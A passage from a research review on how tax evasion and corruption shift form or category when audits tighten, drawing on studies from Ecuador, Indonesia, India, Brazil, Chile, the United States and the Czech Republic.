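| Extra duty on small shipments | +21.9 |
| Fees for inspecting them | −28.0 |
| Duty lost on goods that moved elsewhere | −33.3 |
| Inspection fees saved on goods that moved | +2.7 |
| Net effect | −36.8 |

Displacement accounts for most of the loss, but the policy would have lost about $6 million even if no importer had changed routes. The government paid at least $225 for each inspection, while a shipment worth $1,000 brought in only $178 in duty at the average tariff of 17.8 percent.

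The loss came from extending inspections to small shipments and is not evidence that inspecting imports fails in general. *Integrity for Hire* (Yang, 2008) found that countries that hired private firms to inspect imports before shipment later collected much more import duty. Their other tax revenue did not grow noticeably faster, so a general improvement in tax collection is unlikely to explain the increase. An inspection programme may well raise revenue overall and still lose money when the government extends it to small shipments and leaves importers another way to avoid duty.

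### When costs need an invoice

When a tax authority sees costs rise, it can ask for proof, and a firm that wants to claim a false cost then needs a false document. In Ecuador, firms above a certain size had to support their purchases with valid invoice numbers. Some bought invoices from sham suppliers, which Ecuadorian officials call ghost firms, and used the invoices to deduct purchases that never took place.

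At 2010 rates, a false $4,000 invoice would cut a profitable firm's income tax by $850 and its employees' share of the profit by $600. The firm could also use the invoice to reduce its value-added tax, a sales tax that firms pay after subtracting the tax on their own purchases.

*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) measured how common this was. The tax authority had looked for suppliers that filed no return or declared very little income, although other firms claimed to have bought a lot from them. Officials tried to visit or contact each one, published the names of those they could not find, and gave them a chance to prove they existed. That left 811 ghost firms.

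In 2015 about 5 percent of firms claimed at least one purchase from a firm on the list, and those purchases made up 14 percent of the value of these clients' reported purchases. From 2010 to 2015 the claims totaled $2.1 billion. The true amount is probably higher, because some ghost firms must have escaped detection. Larger firms and firms with high-income owners were more likely to use ghost invoices.

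The pattern of the claims suggests that the purchases were invented, although some of these firms might have used a ghost firm's invoice to document real goods bought from an unregistered trader who could not issue a valid one. In December, clients recorded more than twice as many ghost purchases as in an average month from January to June, while their purchases from real suppliers were only about 6 percent higher. By December a firm roughly knows its profit for the year and can work out how much it needs to hide. Also, 6.5 percent of ghost purchases were multiples of $500, compared with 0.7 percent of purchases from real suppliers.

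Many of the false invoices were for just under $5,000. Buyers had to pay anything above that amount through the formal financial system, so the ghost firm would have needed a traceable bank account and the buyer would have had to transfer money. Purchases from real suppliers did not cluster below the limit. The false claims were therefore concentrated in a less reviewed category. However, the limit applied throughout the period, so we can't tell how many of them would have been larger without it.

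The study also does not show that the need for invoices created the market for false ones. Showing this would require a comparison with similar firms that did not need invoices. Carrillo and colleagues point out that the smallest businesses could claim some deductions without showing receipts, so they had little reason to buy false ones unless they expected an audit. But the data did not include those businesses.

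Electronic invoicing could let an authority check purchases sooner, but sham suppliers can issue electronic invoices too. Officials would still have to find out whether the supplier exists and has declared the sale. According to Carrillo and colleagues, even countries with very capable tax administrations do not match every deduction with a seller's declared income in real time.

### Checking the false costs directly

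Closing ghost firms does little good if their operators can open new ones. The registered owner may be another shell company, a dead person or someone whose identity the operators have stolen. In 2016 the Ecuadorian authority pursued the ghost firms' clients instead, because an established company can't easily disappear. It sent 2,382 notices to 1,589 companies, challenging purchases they had claimed between 2010 and 2015. In each notice, the authority listed the disputed amount and asked the company to remove it and pay the missing tax.

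About a quarter of the notices led to a correction within 90 days. For every dollar the authority challenged, the companies that responded removed 98 cents from the cost lines they reduced. But their total costs fell by only 72 cents, because some companies also raised their labour, inventory or financial costs. These increases offset 26 cents of the reduction, or about 27 percent, far below the 96 percent offset rate for the earlier notices about revenue.

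The companies could also have offset the correction by declaring less revenue. On average, they lowered their declared revenue by about $10,000 per notice, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while their declared costs fell by about $182,000. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that the companies were afraid to lower revenue further because the authority could compare their sales with their customers' purchase records.

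The paper contrasts this result with seven studies in which firms under pressure to declare more revenue also declared much higher costs. These include the American study and research on the earlier Ecuadorian notices, as well as studies from Armenia, Ethiopia and China.

The 2016 notices raised $20.6 million in additional declared tax within three months, about ten times as much as the almost 8,000 notices about revenue. Part of the difference arose because the authority had already identified the sham suppliers and wrote mainly to companies that had claimed large amounts from them. The median amount in dispute was about $181,000. Notices to smaller clients would probably bring in less each.

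The corrections show what companies did with old returns once the authority had found the false purchases, but not what they claimed the following year. A client could turn to a ghost firm not yet on the list, and Carrillo and colleagues warn that if the authority repeats the exercise, operators may replace their ghost firms more often to keep the list out of date.

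## When public spending is audited, does the theft change form?

Displacement is harder to measure in public spending than in Ecuador's tax returns because an official can profit without reporting a false number. Olken's 2003–2004 experiment on Indonesian village roads is one of the most careful attempts to measure it.

### What a village road really cost

The roads were part of a national programme, financed by a World Bank loan, that gave villages money for small projects. The study covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its government usually spent in a year. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at village meetings.

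The team could steal in two main ways. It could have a supplier overstate the delivery on the receipt and share the difference. It could also charge the project for labour that villagers had given for free, or for more workers than it had paid.

After construction, engineers dug ten holes at random points along each road, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. From these depths and the road's length and width, they estimated how much of each material the team had used. Surveyors collected three to five local prices for each material and used the median. They got these prices only from people outside the village, since the project's own suppliers might have been involved in fraud. They also asked workers about their wages and which tasks villagers had done unpaid.

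Olken then compared these estimates with the village's accounts, item by item. The accounts had to add up to the full grant, so a team that stole money had to overstate the cost of some item. On average, about 24 percent of reported spending was missing. The true figure could be somewhat lower if builders normally lose more material than his test roads suggested. That error would affect audited and unaudited villages alike, so it matters much less for the comparison between them.

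### What the audits changed

A village in this programme normally had about a 4 percent chance of an audit by the government's development audit agency. Olken randomly selected subdistricts and raised the chance to 100 percent for every study village in them. The villages learned of this after the programme had fixed their budgets but before they bought materials. The auditors would inspect the accounts and the road, then read out their findings at an open village meeting.

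In the villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7 percent of the spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in the audited villages. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, or 30 percent of what would otherwise have gone missing. His estimates range from roughly five to nine points, depending on which items and statistical adjustments he included.

Better building is an unlikely explanation for this result. Skilled builders could have produced it by wasting less material, but they should also get inexpensive details right, such as packing the surface firmly or choosing rocks of the right shape, and the audits did not improve those. More careful bookkeeping is also unlikely, because the gap seems to have closed when villages spent more on materials and labour, not when they reported less, although the estimates behind this are imprecise.

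Even in villages without a guaranteed audit, the prices that teams reported were almost exactly right. All the missing money was in misreported quantities, which villagers find harder to check than prices.

Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Auditors found problems in 90 percent of these villages, but most were procedural. Half had not kept their daily ledger properly, 38 percent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17 percent lacked some receipts. Such failings are awkward to explain at a village meeting but seldom prove theft. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, which suggests that officials worried more about losing votes than about being prosecuted.

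Olken's estimates show no sign that teams moved their false claims into spending the engineers did not measure. The engineers measured the items that made up 90 percent of reported spending on the roads. Olken calculates that other reported spending was slightly lower in audited villages, by about $37 each.

### Paid work for relatives

The auditors didn't check who worked on the road, but Olken surveyed more than 3,000 households about it. He asked whether anyone in the household had worked on the road for pay and whether the respondent was related to a village official or to the head of the project. In 30 percent of all households surveyed, someone had done paid work on the road.

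The audits made relatives of village officials about eight percentage points more likely to have such work, and relatives of the project head about 14 points more likely. Other villagers' chances barely changed. The effect could be anywhere from one to 15 points for officials' relatives and from two to 26 points for the project head's relatives.

The gain here may have changed form, from stolen money to jobs for relatives. An official would normally prefer cash, which he can spend as he likes, but if an audit makes stealing it too risky, he can still steer wages to his family. An official who wanted a good road may also have hired relatives because they were the best workers available. He might know which of his cousins can build a wall, and trust them to work unsupervised.

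Olken tried to determine whether officials facing audits hired more relatives out of favouritism or because they wanted reliable workers. If they wanted reliable workers, they should also have hired more people with many social ties, because research on small loans suggests that such ties discourage people from letting others down. Villagers who took part in many social activities were more likely to work on the roads, but the audits did not noticeably increase their chances. Relatives were also more likely than otherwise similar villagers to get the better-paid skilled jobs, which looks like favouritism, although they could have had skills the survey missed. Olken calls the evidence for favouritism suggestive but "by no means definitive".

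Another of his results complicates the idea that jobs replaced stolen money. In some villages, he distributed anonymous comment forms about the project. On average, the forms did not measurably reduce the missing money, but more of the project head's relatives got work in those villages too. If these jobs were only a substitute for theft, they should have increased mainly where theft fell. Perhaps any kind of scrutiny makes a project head prefer to work with family, either to reward them or because they are less likely to complain about him.

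In Brazil, by contrast, Lauletta and colleagues found that discretionary appointments fell by about 12 percent, with no offsetting rise in other hiring.

Nobody can calculate an offset rate in money for the Indonesian roads. Olken values the reduction in theft at about $468 per village, but he has no comparable figure for the jobs given to relatives. Their wages can't serve as that figure, because a relative who spends ten days spreading gravel has earned his pay, and the village would have paid someone else to do the same work. If he never turned up, his wages should have counted as missing labour, since Olken estimated labour costs from the work the road required.

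The official gains whatever it is worth to him to have his nephew get the job instead of a stranger. The village loses only if the nephew does the work less well, and the stranger loses a chance to earn. Olken didn't measure any of these amounts, but he estimates that the audits left each village about $245 better off after all costs, not counting the jobs. The extra hiring of relatives would have to do more than about $245 of harm per village to outweigh that benefit.

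### From wages to materials

In another part of the experiment, villagers checked the spending. Few people in Java attend a village meeting without a written invitation, and the village head usually decides who gets one. In some villages, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each meeting where the project team explained its spending. Attendance rose by about 40 percent.

The invitations reduced missing labour costs by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall. Villagers had a personal reason to check wages, since someone who had worked for free could discover that the team had charged for the work. Missing gravel made the road worse for everyone, so each villager could leave it to others to complain.

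Theft may also have moved from wages to materials. In the simplest comparison, missing labour fell by 18.7 points and missing materials rose by 1.4 points. Labour made up about 20 percent of road spending and materials about 68 percent, so the fall was worth roughly 3.7 percent of the road's cost and the rise about 1 percent. The rise therefore offset around 25 percent of the fall, but the estimate for materials is so uncertain that the true share could be zero or more than 100 percent. Olken reports that the shift was larger in villages that also expected an audit, though usually not by enough to rule out chance.

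A similar pattern appeared in India's national employment scheme, which entitles every rural household to up to 100 days of paid work a year. The state of Andhra Pradesh holds "social audits", in which local people help check the scheme's records. Afridi and Iversen (2022) found that the amount lost per irregularity in labour spending fell modestly, while irregularities in spending on materials increased. Workers lose much more when an official steals their wages than when he overpays for cement.

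In both countries, audits could have moved theft to another line of the same accounts. One weakness of the Indian evidence is that its figures on irregularities come from the audit reports themselves. Auditors and villagers may have become better at finding false claims for materials, and Afridi and Iversen found signs of this. The number of recorded irregularities could then rise even if officials stole no more than before. In Indonesia, Olken's engineers measured every road in the same way, so his results don't depend on how good the auditors were.

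### Absent nurses with an official excuse

In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) evaluated a scheme that tied nurses' pay to attendance in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, in northern India. A local charity, Seva Mandir, installed machines that printed the date and time, and each monitored nurse had to stamp a register three times a day. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month lost pay for every recorded absence. If this happened in a second month, the district was supposed to suspend her.

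To judge whether the scheme worked, the researchers sent field officers to the health centres without warning rather than relying on the registers. The findings below are from centres with a single nurse, which Seva Mandir monitored only on Mondays.

| Nurse present on Mondays | May–October 2006 | November 2006–June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored centres | 59% | 43% |
| Comparison centres | 30% | 43% |

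The size of the early gain is uncertain, partly because the visits to comparison centres began only in September. The later figures are clearer and show no benefit.

As nurses came to work less often, the registers showed more "exempt days", when a nurse had official duties elsewhere, and more days with a "machine problem", but no increase in absences. Neither category counted as an absence, so very few nurses lost any pay. Days that would earlier have cost them money had moved to another line of the same report.

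Some nurses may have been at work elsewhere. The field officers looked for them only at or near the health centre, so a nurse vaccinating children in a distant village would have counted as absent. But the district had told nurses to stay at their centres on Mondays, with no meetings or field visits, and exempt days rose on Mondays too. Official meetings had not increased, and the additional exempt days were for surveys, immunisation work and other field duties that nobody could verify. Banerjee and colleagues asked the local health centres for their lists of these duties, but the officials refused to share them.

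A nurse's supervisors had to confirm each exempt day, so either they sent her on field duties knowing that she would stay at home, or she invented the duties and they accepted her story. Banerjee and colleagues regard the two as essentially equivalent. In both cases, the official responsible for checking the exemption accepted a false one. The theory in which one person weighs the risk of two false claims leaves this out, because a nurse's risk depended on whether her supervisors were willing to check.

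Supervisors had little reason to be strict. The head of the district had introduced the penalties, but the health administration had to deal with the nurses' complaints. It could follow the rules on paper and avoid conflict by accepting excuses. Attitudes to doctors' attendance appear to have been similar elsewhere in India. *Deal with the Devil* (2014), a presentation on monitoring staff at primary health centres, reports that local health officers expected doctors to be present only half the time and ignored attendance when they ranked staff. It also concludes that monitoring can improve health but that other forms of corruption increase.

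Nurses could cause machine problems themselves. Once a machine stopped working, nobody could monitor the nurse until she met a repairer at the centre, so she had a reason to stay away. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. In September 2007 Seva Mandir began requiring nurses to bring broken machines to a nearby office and collect them within three days. Nurses then no longer gained by being hard to find, but the published results end before this change.

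During the first six months, nurses in monitored single-nurse centres were also 23 percentage points more likely than those in comparison centres to be present on days without monitoring, so the scheme did not push absences onto those days.

### When the job itself is worth less

An official who steals risks losing the job, and with it the chance to steal later. This risk can link two otherwise unrelated kinds of theft. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, studied the link in the Indian employment scheme, this time in the state of Orissa. They looked at the effect of a change in the wage. Orissa had no systematic audit at the time.

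Local officials recorded how much each person had worked, and the government paid accordingly. Suppose someone worked ten days at an official wage of 55 rupees a day. An official could report 20 days, collect 1,100 rupees, pay the worker 45 rupees for each of the ten days and keep the remaining 650. Niehaus and Sukhtankar measured such theft by interviewing the people named in the records and comparing their answers with the official figures.

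In May 2007 the state raised the daily wage to 70 rupees. This made each invented day of work more valuable to officials, and they invented more of them. But about 30 percent of projects paid workers by output, such as the amount of earth they dug, and their rates did not change. Theft from these projects fell, both in absolute terms and relative to neighbouring Andhra Pradesh.

Niehaus and Sukhtankar call this the "golden goose" effect. Once officials expected to steal more from future daily-wage projects, they had more to lose by getting caught, so they took fewer risks on everything else. Niehaus and Sukhtankar roughly estimate that, because of this caution, theft rose 64 percent less than it would have after a temporary wage increase.

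The same reasoning predicts that audits can shift theft from one kind of project to another. Suppose an official expects to steal $2,000 in the future by keeping their job. Taking an extra $50 from an output-based project raises the chance of dismissal by three percentage points, for an expected cost of $60, so the official leaves the money alone. Then the government introduces permanent audits of daily-wage projects, and the official's expected future theft falls to $1,000. The expected cost of taking the $50 falls to $30, so the official takes it. The two kinds of theft are substitutes because both put the same job at risk.

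A single audit would not push theft into other projects, because it doesn't change later opportunities to steal. In Niehaus and Sukhtankar's model, a temporary crackdown on daily-wage projects reduces theft there without affecting other projects, while a permanent one reduces theft less and shifts some of it to the other projects. A short trial could therefore make audits look more effective than they would be as a lasting policy.

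The researchers found less theft where more daily-wage projects lay ahead, but no consistent relationship between theft and the projects that had recently ended. This counts against two other explanations for why theft fell on one kind of project as it became more profitable on another, which are that officials wanted only a certain income or had limited time to falsify records. In that case, past opportunities should matter as much as future ones, because an official who had just stolen a lot would also need less. The researchers also found no evidence that the wage increase changed how often senior officials visited.

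The two kinds of project appear in the same official records, so this is closest to a move between lines of one report. It also shows that officials consider future theft when deciding how much to steal today. But the observed change followed a wage increase, and the study did not test the prediction about permanent audits.

### Vendors who move to another town

An official usually stays in one town, but the businesses that sell to the town can look for customers elsewhere. Lichand and Fernandes (2019), in *The Dark Side of the Contract*, used Brazil's audit lottery to examine whether vendors do this. In the bargain the paper describes, a vendor helps an official with the complicated paperwork for a public purchase, and in return the official writes the requirements to suit that vendor or lets it overcharge later. If an audit makes the official unwilling to continue, the vendor can offer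 the same help in another town.

They used contract records from the state of São Paulo for 2011 to 2015 and measured over-invoicing as the difference between the amount invoiced and the amount budgeted for the goods or services. They compared contracts by whether the town's officials or the vendor had already been audited. The changes below are relative to contracts in which neither had been audited.

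| Who had been through an audit | Spending on the contract | Probability of over-invoicing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the town's officials | Down by up to 29% | Down by at least 29% |
| Only the vendor, in another town | Up by up to 23% | Up by at least 47% |

Lichand and Fernandes estimated the overall effect by weighting each type of contract by how common it was. If vendors' moves are ignored, audits appear to have made over-invoicing about 6 percent less likely in programmes funded by federal and state transfers. With the moves included, it became 0.65 percent more likely, so the offset rate, counted in contracts, is slightly above 100 percent. For programmes that towns paid for themselves, including the moves shrank the estimated fall in the amount over-invoiced from almost 90 percent to less than 22 percent, and the smaller figure could be due to chance.

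The correction is so large because displacement lowers the loss in the audited town and also raises it in the town used for comparison. For example, two towns might each lose $100,000 a year to over-invoicing. An audit reduces the loss in one to $60,000, but a vendor then moves to the other and raises its loss to $130,000. A researcher who compares the towns sees a gap of $70,000 and may credit the audit with all of it, even though the total loss has fallen by only $10,000.

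This was less of a danger in Indonesia, where villages built the roads without contractors. Olken also found that the amount of money missing in unaudited villages did not depend on their distance from the nearest audited village.

In the Brazilian study, vendors moved to other towns, but they may have done so for lawful reasons. Honest officials may buy less after an audit because they fear punishment for a paperwork mistake, and vendors that lose their orders have to find new customers. The increase in over-invoicing suggests that not all of the business that moved was legitimate. But an invoice can exceed a budget because costs were higher than expected, which may happen more often when a vendor starts work in an unfamiliar town.

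The lottery also did not randomize which vendors were exposed to audits. A company that sells to 20 towns is more likely to have been exposed to one than a company that sells to a single town, and large companies may bill differently anyway. Lichand and Fernandes found the same pattern when they used distance to the previous year's audits instead, which makes the result more credible but may not fully separate the effect of selling to many towns from the effect of being exposed to audits.

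If officials buy less, the public may suffer even when the theft only changes form. In the year after an audit within 75 kilometres, towns had fewer hospital beds per person and lower immunisation coverage, and more people died of preventable causes. Spending did not fall as clearly on health services that depended less on public purchasing.

Brazil's audit agency also chose towns at random for courses in public management, and the results offer some evidence about why officials pull back. In new contracts, trained officials made fewer invoicing and billing mistakes without spending less, and vendors who arrived after an audit elsewhere found it harder to expand their sales in those towns. This fits the idea that vendors gain influence partly because officials need help with the rules. But knowing the rules better may also have helped officials see where auditors were unlikely to look. After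 an audit, over-invoicing fell in a town's new contracts but rose in its existing ones, and the increase was larger where officials had been trained.

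## Do people under audit choose the categories that get fewer checks?

Stolen wages and invented costs are improper in any category. A choice between two lawful procedures is harder to judge, because even an honest official may prefer the one that auditors check less. The most detailed evidence on such choices comes from public purchasing in Chile.

### Auctions and direct contracts in Chile

About 1,350 Chilean public bodies, from ministries to schools, buy through a national online platform. In an auction, the buyer publishes its criteria in advance, any qualified firm can bid, and losing firms can complain about irregularities. In a direct contract, the buyer picks a supplier after getting one or three quotes and must give one of 21 permitted reasons, such as an emergency or the lack of another supplier. In 2011 and 2012, auctions accounted for 64 percent of spending on the platform and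 direct contracts for 18 percent. Most of the rest went on products whose terms a central agency had already negotiated.

The government had been urging officials to hold more auctions, and the national comptroller assumed that its audits would encourage this too. Gerardino and colleagues tested that assumption using the comptroller's secret scoring system. The comptroller scored each public body's importance, based mainly on its size, and for medium-risk bodies it used cutoffs in that score to help decide which to audit. The cutoffs were unrelated to the value of any contract, and the public bodies didn't know they existed. Bodies just above a cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than otherwise similar bodies just below it.

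The auditors examined contracts from earlier years, while the researchers looked at what each body bought in the year of the audit. The ranges below cover the researchers' four preferred estimates.

| Share of spending or purchases | Just below the cutoff | Difference just above it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending through auctions | 64–67% | −6.9 to −8.9 |
| Spending through direct contracts | 11–14% | +6.1 to +7.7 |
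| Spending through auctions with more than three bidders | 32–33% | −5.1 to −8.4 |
| Spending through direct contracts with one quote | 9–11% | +5.0 to +6.1 |
| Purchases from new suppliers | 16–17% | −2.4 to −4.6 |
| Purchases from large firms | 30–31% | −4.8 to −7.2 |
| Purchases from another region | 43–47% | −3.4 to −6.5 |

The fall in auctions nearly matches the rise in direct contracts, so the audited bodies seem to have bought directly what they would otherwise have auctioned. They didn't spend less overall or switch to different products. Most of the shift came from larger-than-average contracts, for which an auction is more likely to be worth the effort.

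The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The cutoffs changed the chance of an audit for only a few of the bodies just above them, so those few must account for the whole difference in spending. On that basis, an audit moved 34 to 41 percent of a body's spending into direct contracts. Gerardino and colleagues think this looks too large to take at face value, and warn that the calculation is unreliable when the cutoffs affect so few bodies.

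The difference appeared when the audits began and grew during the year. The next year it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. By then the comptroller had also audited some of the bodies below the cutoff. News of the audits may have spread too, since 80 percent of procurement officers in a later survey said they learned about audits from other public bodies.

The shift reduced competition because it was mainly away from auctions with more than three bidders and entirely towards direct contracts that needed only one quote. The winners were more often small, local firms that had sold to the same body before. Officials could have been favouring their friends or simply calling a supplier they knew.

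The evidence on prices is weaker. The researchers could compare prices only for goods sold in clear units, such as litres or kilograms, which made up about 2 percent of spending. Even for these goods, the bodies above the cutoff did not use auctions noticeably less. So the researchers kept the half of the products for which auction use had changed most, and found prices about 10 to 15 percent higher. One of the four estimates could easily be due to chance, and a different way of selecting the products gave 6 to 13 percent. The goods may also have been of better quality, which the data did not record.

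### How a checklist discourages auctions

The comptroller's audit protocol lists 95 checks. Of these, 53 focus on auctions, while only four to seven focus on a direct contract, depending on its size. Most of the rest, such as checking that the goods arrived, apply to any purchase. In an auction, the auditors check details like whether the call for bids gave the email address of the officer in charge and whether every member of the evaluation committee endorsed its report. In a direct contract, they mainly check that the officer explained the choice and collected the required quotes.

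Suppose each check has a 2 percent chance of finding a slip by an honest officer. An auction with 53 checks would then produce an average of 1.06 findings (53 × 0.02), and a direct contract with five checks would produce 0.1 (5 × 0.02). If the slips are independent, auditors have a 66 percent chance of finding at least one in the auction and a 10 percent chance in the direct contract. An officer can therefore avoid most findings by choosing the direct contract, without being any more careful.

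In actual audits, the gap was smaller. The comptroller agreed to carry out extra audits of 18 public bodies in 2015 and record every check on 105 contracts. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, the auditors knew only that the comptroller was trying out a new approach. They made about 51 checks on the average auction and 19 on the average direct contract, and found about twice as many infractions in auctions as in direct contracts.

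The checks that apply to every purchase help explain the difference from the simple calculation. Adding 24 of them to each side of the example makes the expected findings 1.54 and 0.58, a ratio of 2.7 to one instead of more than ten to one.

Work on auctions did not seem more careless than work on direct contracts. The auditors found about eight infractions per 100 checks on auctions and nine per 100 on direct contracts, so auctions produced more findings mainly because they got more checks. Over 80 percent of the additional infractions concerned the steps leading to the choice of supplier, where the two procedures differ most. Auctions also triggered a formal investigation more often, in 24 percent of cases against 12 percent for direct contracts, but the sample is small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

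The government had said it would pursue the overuse of direct contracts, so before the audits officers had reason to expect difficult questions about them. But the comptroller had not changed its protocol, and officers who went through an audit could see that auctions still got most of the checks. Gerardino and colleagues call this "auditing by checklist". Checking both types of purchase equally would remove this reason to avoid auctions. Unlike the offender in Becker's model, these officers could avoid auctions out of fear of making mistakes, without wanting to break any rule.

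The researchers surveyed 213 procurement officers in 2021 to find out how serious they thought the consequences of an audit finding would be. Fewer than 20 percent thought that dismissal, demotion or a criminal penalty was very likely, but 66 percent thought a reprimand was very likely, and 45 percent said the same about harm to their careers. Around three-quarters rated a finding as at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their income for a year. Only 27 percent of the officers who received the survey answered it, almost a decade after the audits in the main study.

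The researchers also tested two other explanations for the shift and found little support for either. The first was that officers bought as they pleased because they expected no audit the following year. But the comptroller was no less likely to audit these bodies the next year, and only about 4 percent of the surveyed officers thought purchases made during an audit year were less likely to be audited. The second was that audits took up so much time that officers fell behind and ran into real emergencies. But the median officer spent only five hours on an audit, and fewer than 4 percent said an audit had ever delayed them enough to need an emergency contract.

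The reasons officers gave for their direct contracts are therefore hard to explain innocently. Officers labeled more than half of the shift "emergency". Emergency contracts made up about 1 percent of spending just below the cutoff and about 6 percent just above it. An auditor reviewing such a contract months later has trouble telling whether the purchase was really urgent.

### Hospital patients under observation

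Hospitals in the United States could also choose between two categories. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pays a fixed amount for most inpatient admissions, however long the patient stays. Short inpatient stays were therefore very profitable, and officials suspected that many were unnecessary. A hospital can instead keep a patient under observation and bill the care as outpatient treatment.

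In 2011 Medicare told four private audit firms to look for unnecessary admissions. If a firm rejected an admission, the hospital had to repay Medicare, and the firm kept 9 to 12.5 percent of the money. According to *Hospital short-stay policy issues* (2015), a report by MedPAC, the agency that advises Congress on Medicare, hospitals complained about the cost of appeals and about how seldom they could bill a rejected admission as outpatient care. Both problems gave hospitals a reason to choose observation, a form of outpatient care, from the start.

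*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2023) compares hospitals on either side of the boundaries between auditing firms' territories, because some firms audited far more than others. Hospitals admitted 1.9 percent fewer Medicare patients by 2012 for each additional percentage point of their admissions that auditors reviewed in 2011. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6 percent, while longer stays barely changed.

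Hospitals facing more audits also recorded fewer diagnoses per admission, even though the patients they still admitted were presumably sicker. A hospital can increase its payment by listing more conditions, so Shi suggests that the audits may have reduced this kind of exaggeration too.

To see what happened to the patients, Shi used a rule Medicare introduced in 2013. If a patient's time in hospital included at least two midnights, counting from arrival in the emergency department, the firms could no longer challenge the admission as unnecessary. Suppose two patients each need 35 hours of care. One arrives at 11 p.m. on Monday and leaves at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, after two midnights. The other arrives at 1 a.m. on Tuesday and leaves at noon on Wednesday, after one midnight, so the firms can challenge only the second admission.

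Shi compared patients in Florida who arrived in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after it. Once the rule took effect, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the later arrivals and 0.7 points more likely to place them under observation. The share sent straight home did not change. Counted in patients, the rise in observation therefore offset about 100 percent of the fall in admissions.

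The later arrivals did not seem to be harmed. They were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in the group whose admissions fell most, by about 25 percent. But the Florida records did not include deaths, and a patient can get worse without going back to hospital. Shi also found no increase in return visits or deaths in national Medicare records, but treats that result as only suggestive because those records don't reliably identify emergency visits.

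Hospitals could have cheated by recording a 12:30 a.m. arrival as 11:30 p.m. If many had done so, arrivals would have piled up just before midnight after the rule took effect, but Shi found no sign of this. Staff record the time as soon as a patient walks in, so it may be hard to falsify. Hospitals could also have kept patients until a second midnight. Shi could not see the exact length of each stay, but patients who arrived after midnight did not have more charges or procedures, as they probably would have if many had stayed longer.

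The audits seem to have made hospitals more careful about whom they admitted. Some bought software that checks patients' records against Medicare's rules, and most of the response to the midnight rule came from hospitals that already had this software. Medicare saved an estimated $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits, mainly because hospitals admitted fewer patients. Shi bases this estimate on inpatient payments, but Medicare also pays for observation, so the net saving may have been smaller.

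Hospitals spent about $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a one-time cost in 2011, which is more consistent with spending on software and training than with ongoing paperwork. Admissions also stayed low after Medicare scaled back the audits in 2014.

Recording a patient as under observation is accurate if the rules call for that status. According to HHS OIG's *CMS Could Strengthen Program Safeguards To Prevent and Detect Improper Medicare Payments*, a report by the health department's inspector general, Medicare's administrators generally considered it wrong to bill a stay as inpatient if the hospital did not expect it to last two midnights. Moving those stays to observation corrected the label, though the label can affect what patients owe.

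### Contracts just below a limit

A reform in the Czech Republic allowed public bodies to choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts below new value limits. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contract values then bunched just below these limits, especially for construction and services. The limits concerned open competition, not audits, but they gave officials a similar reason to prefer one category over another. A law that applies above a set amount of training compute could give AI developers a similar reason to stay just below it.

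Bunching alone proves little, because contract values may cluster for other reasons, such as a preference for round numbers. Palguta and Pertold explain in an earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, that they compared contract values before and after the reform, which removes any clustering that predates it.

Suppose that before a reform, 40 contracts a year fall just below the future limit and 40 just above it. After the reform, 65 fall below and 15 above. About 25 contracts have probably moved, but these totals don't show which ones or how. An official may have deliberately underestimated the cost of a road, which is misreporting. Another may have split one road into two contracts, which can evade the rules even if both values are accurate. A third may have built a shorter road.

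Palguta (2016), which includes the same study as a chapter, reports that the manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide who owns them. An official who only wanted to save time would have no obvious reason to prefer such firms, though anonymous ownership doesn't prove that anyone stole money.

*Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found that Italian public bodies led by appointed officials kept the value of construction contracts just below limits on their discretion, while those led by elected officials did not. The researchers also point out that rules to prevent the misuse of money can make it harder for a government to do its work, so some officials may have avoided the limits for that reason.

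### Misreporting, caution or improvement?

Suppose a Chilean hospital planned to auction a $20,000 contract for bed linen, but after an audit it buys the linen directly, and the purchasing officer gives the reason as "emergency". If the hospital still has plenty of linen, the officer has misreported. If the officer waited until the linen ran out, the reason is true, but the officer created the emergency to avoid an auction. The purchase record would be accurate in this second case, so auditors would have to check when the officer first knew the hospital needed linen.

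An officer could also avoid an auction only because it now seems too risky, and give a true reason that the rules allow, such as the lack of another qualified supplier. The officer is being cautious and hasn't lied, but the hospital may pay more if an auction would have attracted a supplier the officer didn't know about.

The switch from auctions to direct contracts might be an improvement. Auctions take time and may attract only one bidder. Gerardino and colleagues cite research showing that more discretion can lower costs and improve quality, particularly in capable governments, and Chile's government is capable by international standards. But they also cite studies finding that auctions lead to lower prices than direct contracts.

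The Chilean shift probably had more than one cause. The jump in emergency contracts suggests misreporting or deliberate delay, because the audits took too little time to have caused that many real emergencies. But the researchers did not investigate individual emergencies, so nobody knows how many were false. A general improvement in purchasing seems a less likely explanation, because the shift mainly affected larger contracts and auctions that had attracted several bidders, and prices appear to have risen where the researchers could compare them.

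The evidence for improvement is stronger for the American hospitals than for Chile. Shi could examine what happened to patients as well as the change of category, and the patients hospitals stopped admitting did not return more often. A similar test in Chile would require comparing the price and quality of what each body bought, and the records don't allow that for most purchases.

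## Do companies relabel expenses when oversight tightens?

In December 2012 China's leaders issued rules against lavish banquets, travel and gifts at public expense, and in 2013 a national campaign put the same pressure on state-owned companies. Many of these companies published their spending on "receptions", a category that covers meals, gifts and tickets to tourist sites for business guests. A company that wanted to look frugal could hold fewer banquets or relabel the expense, which means recording the same spending under another heading.

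### The missing reception line

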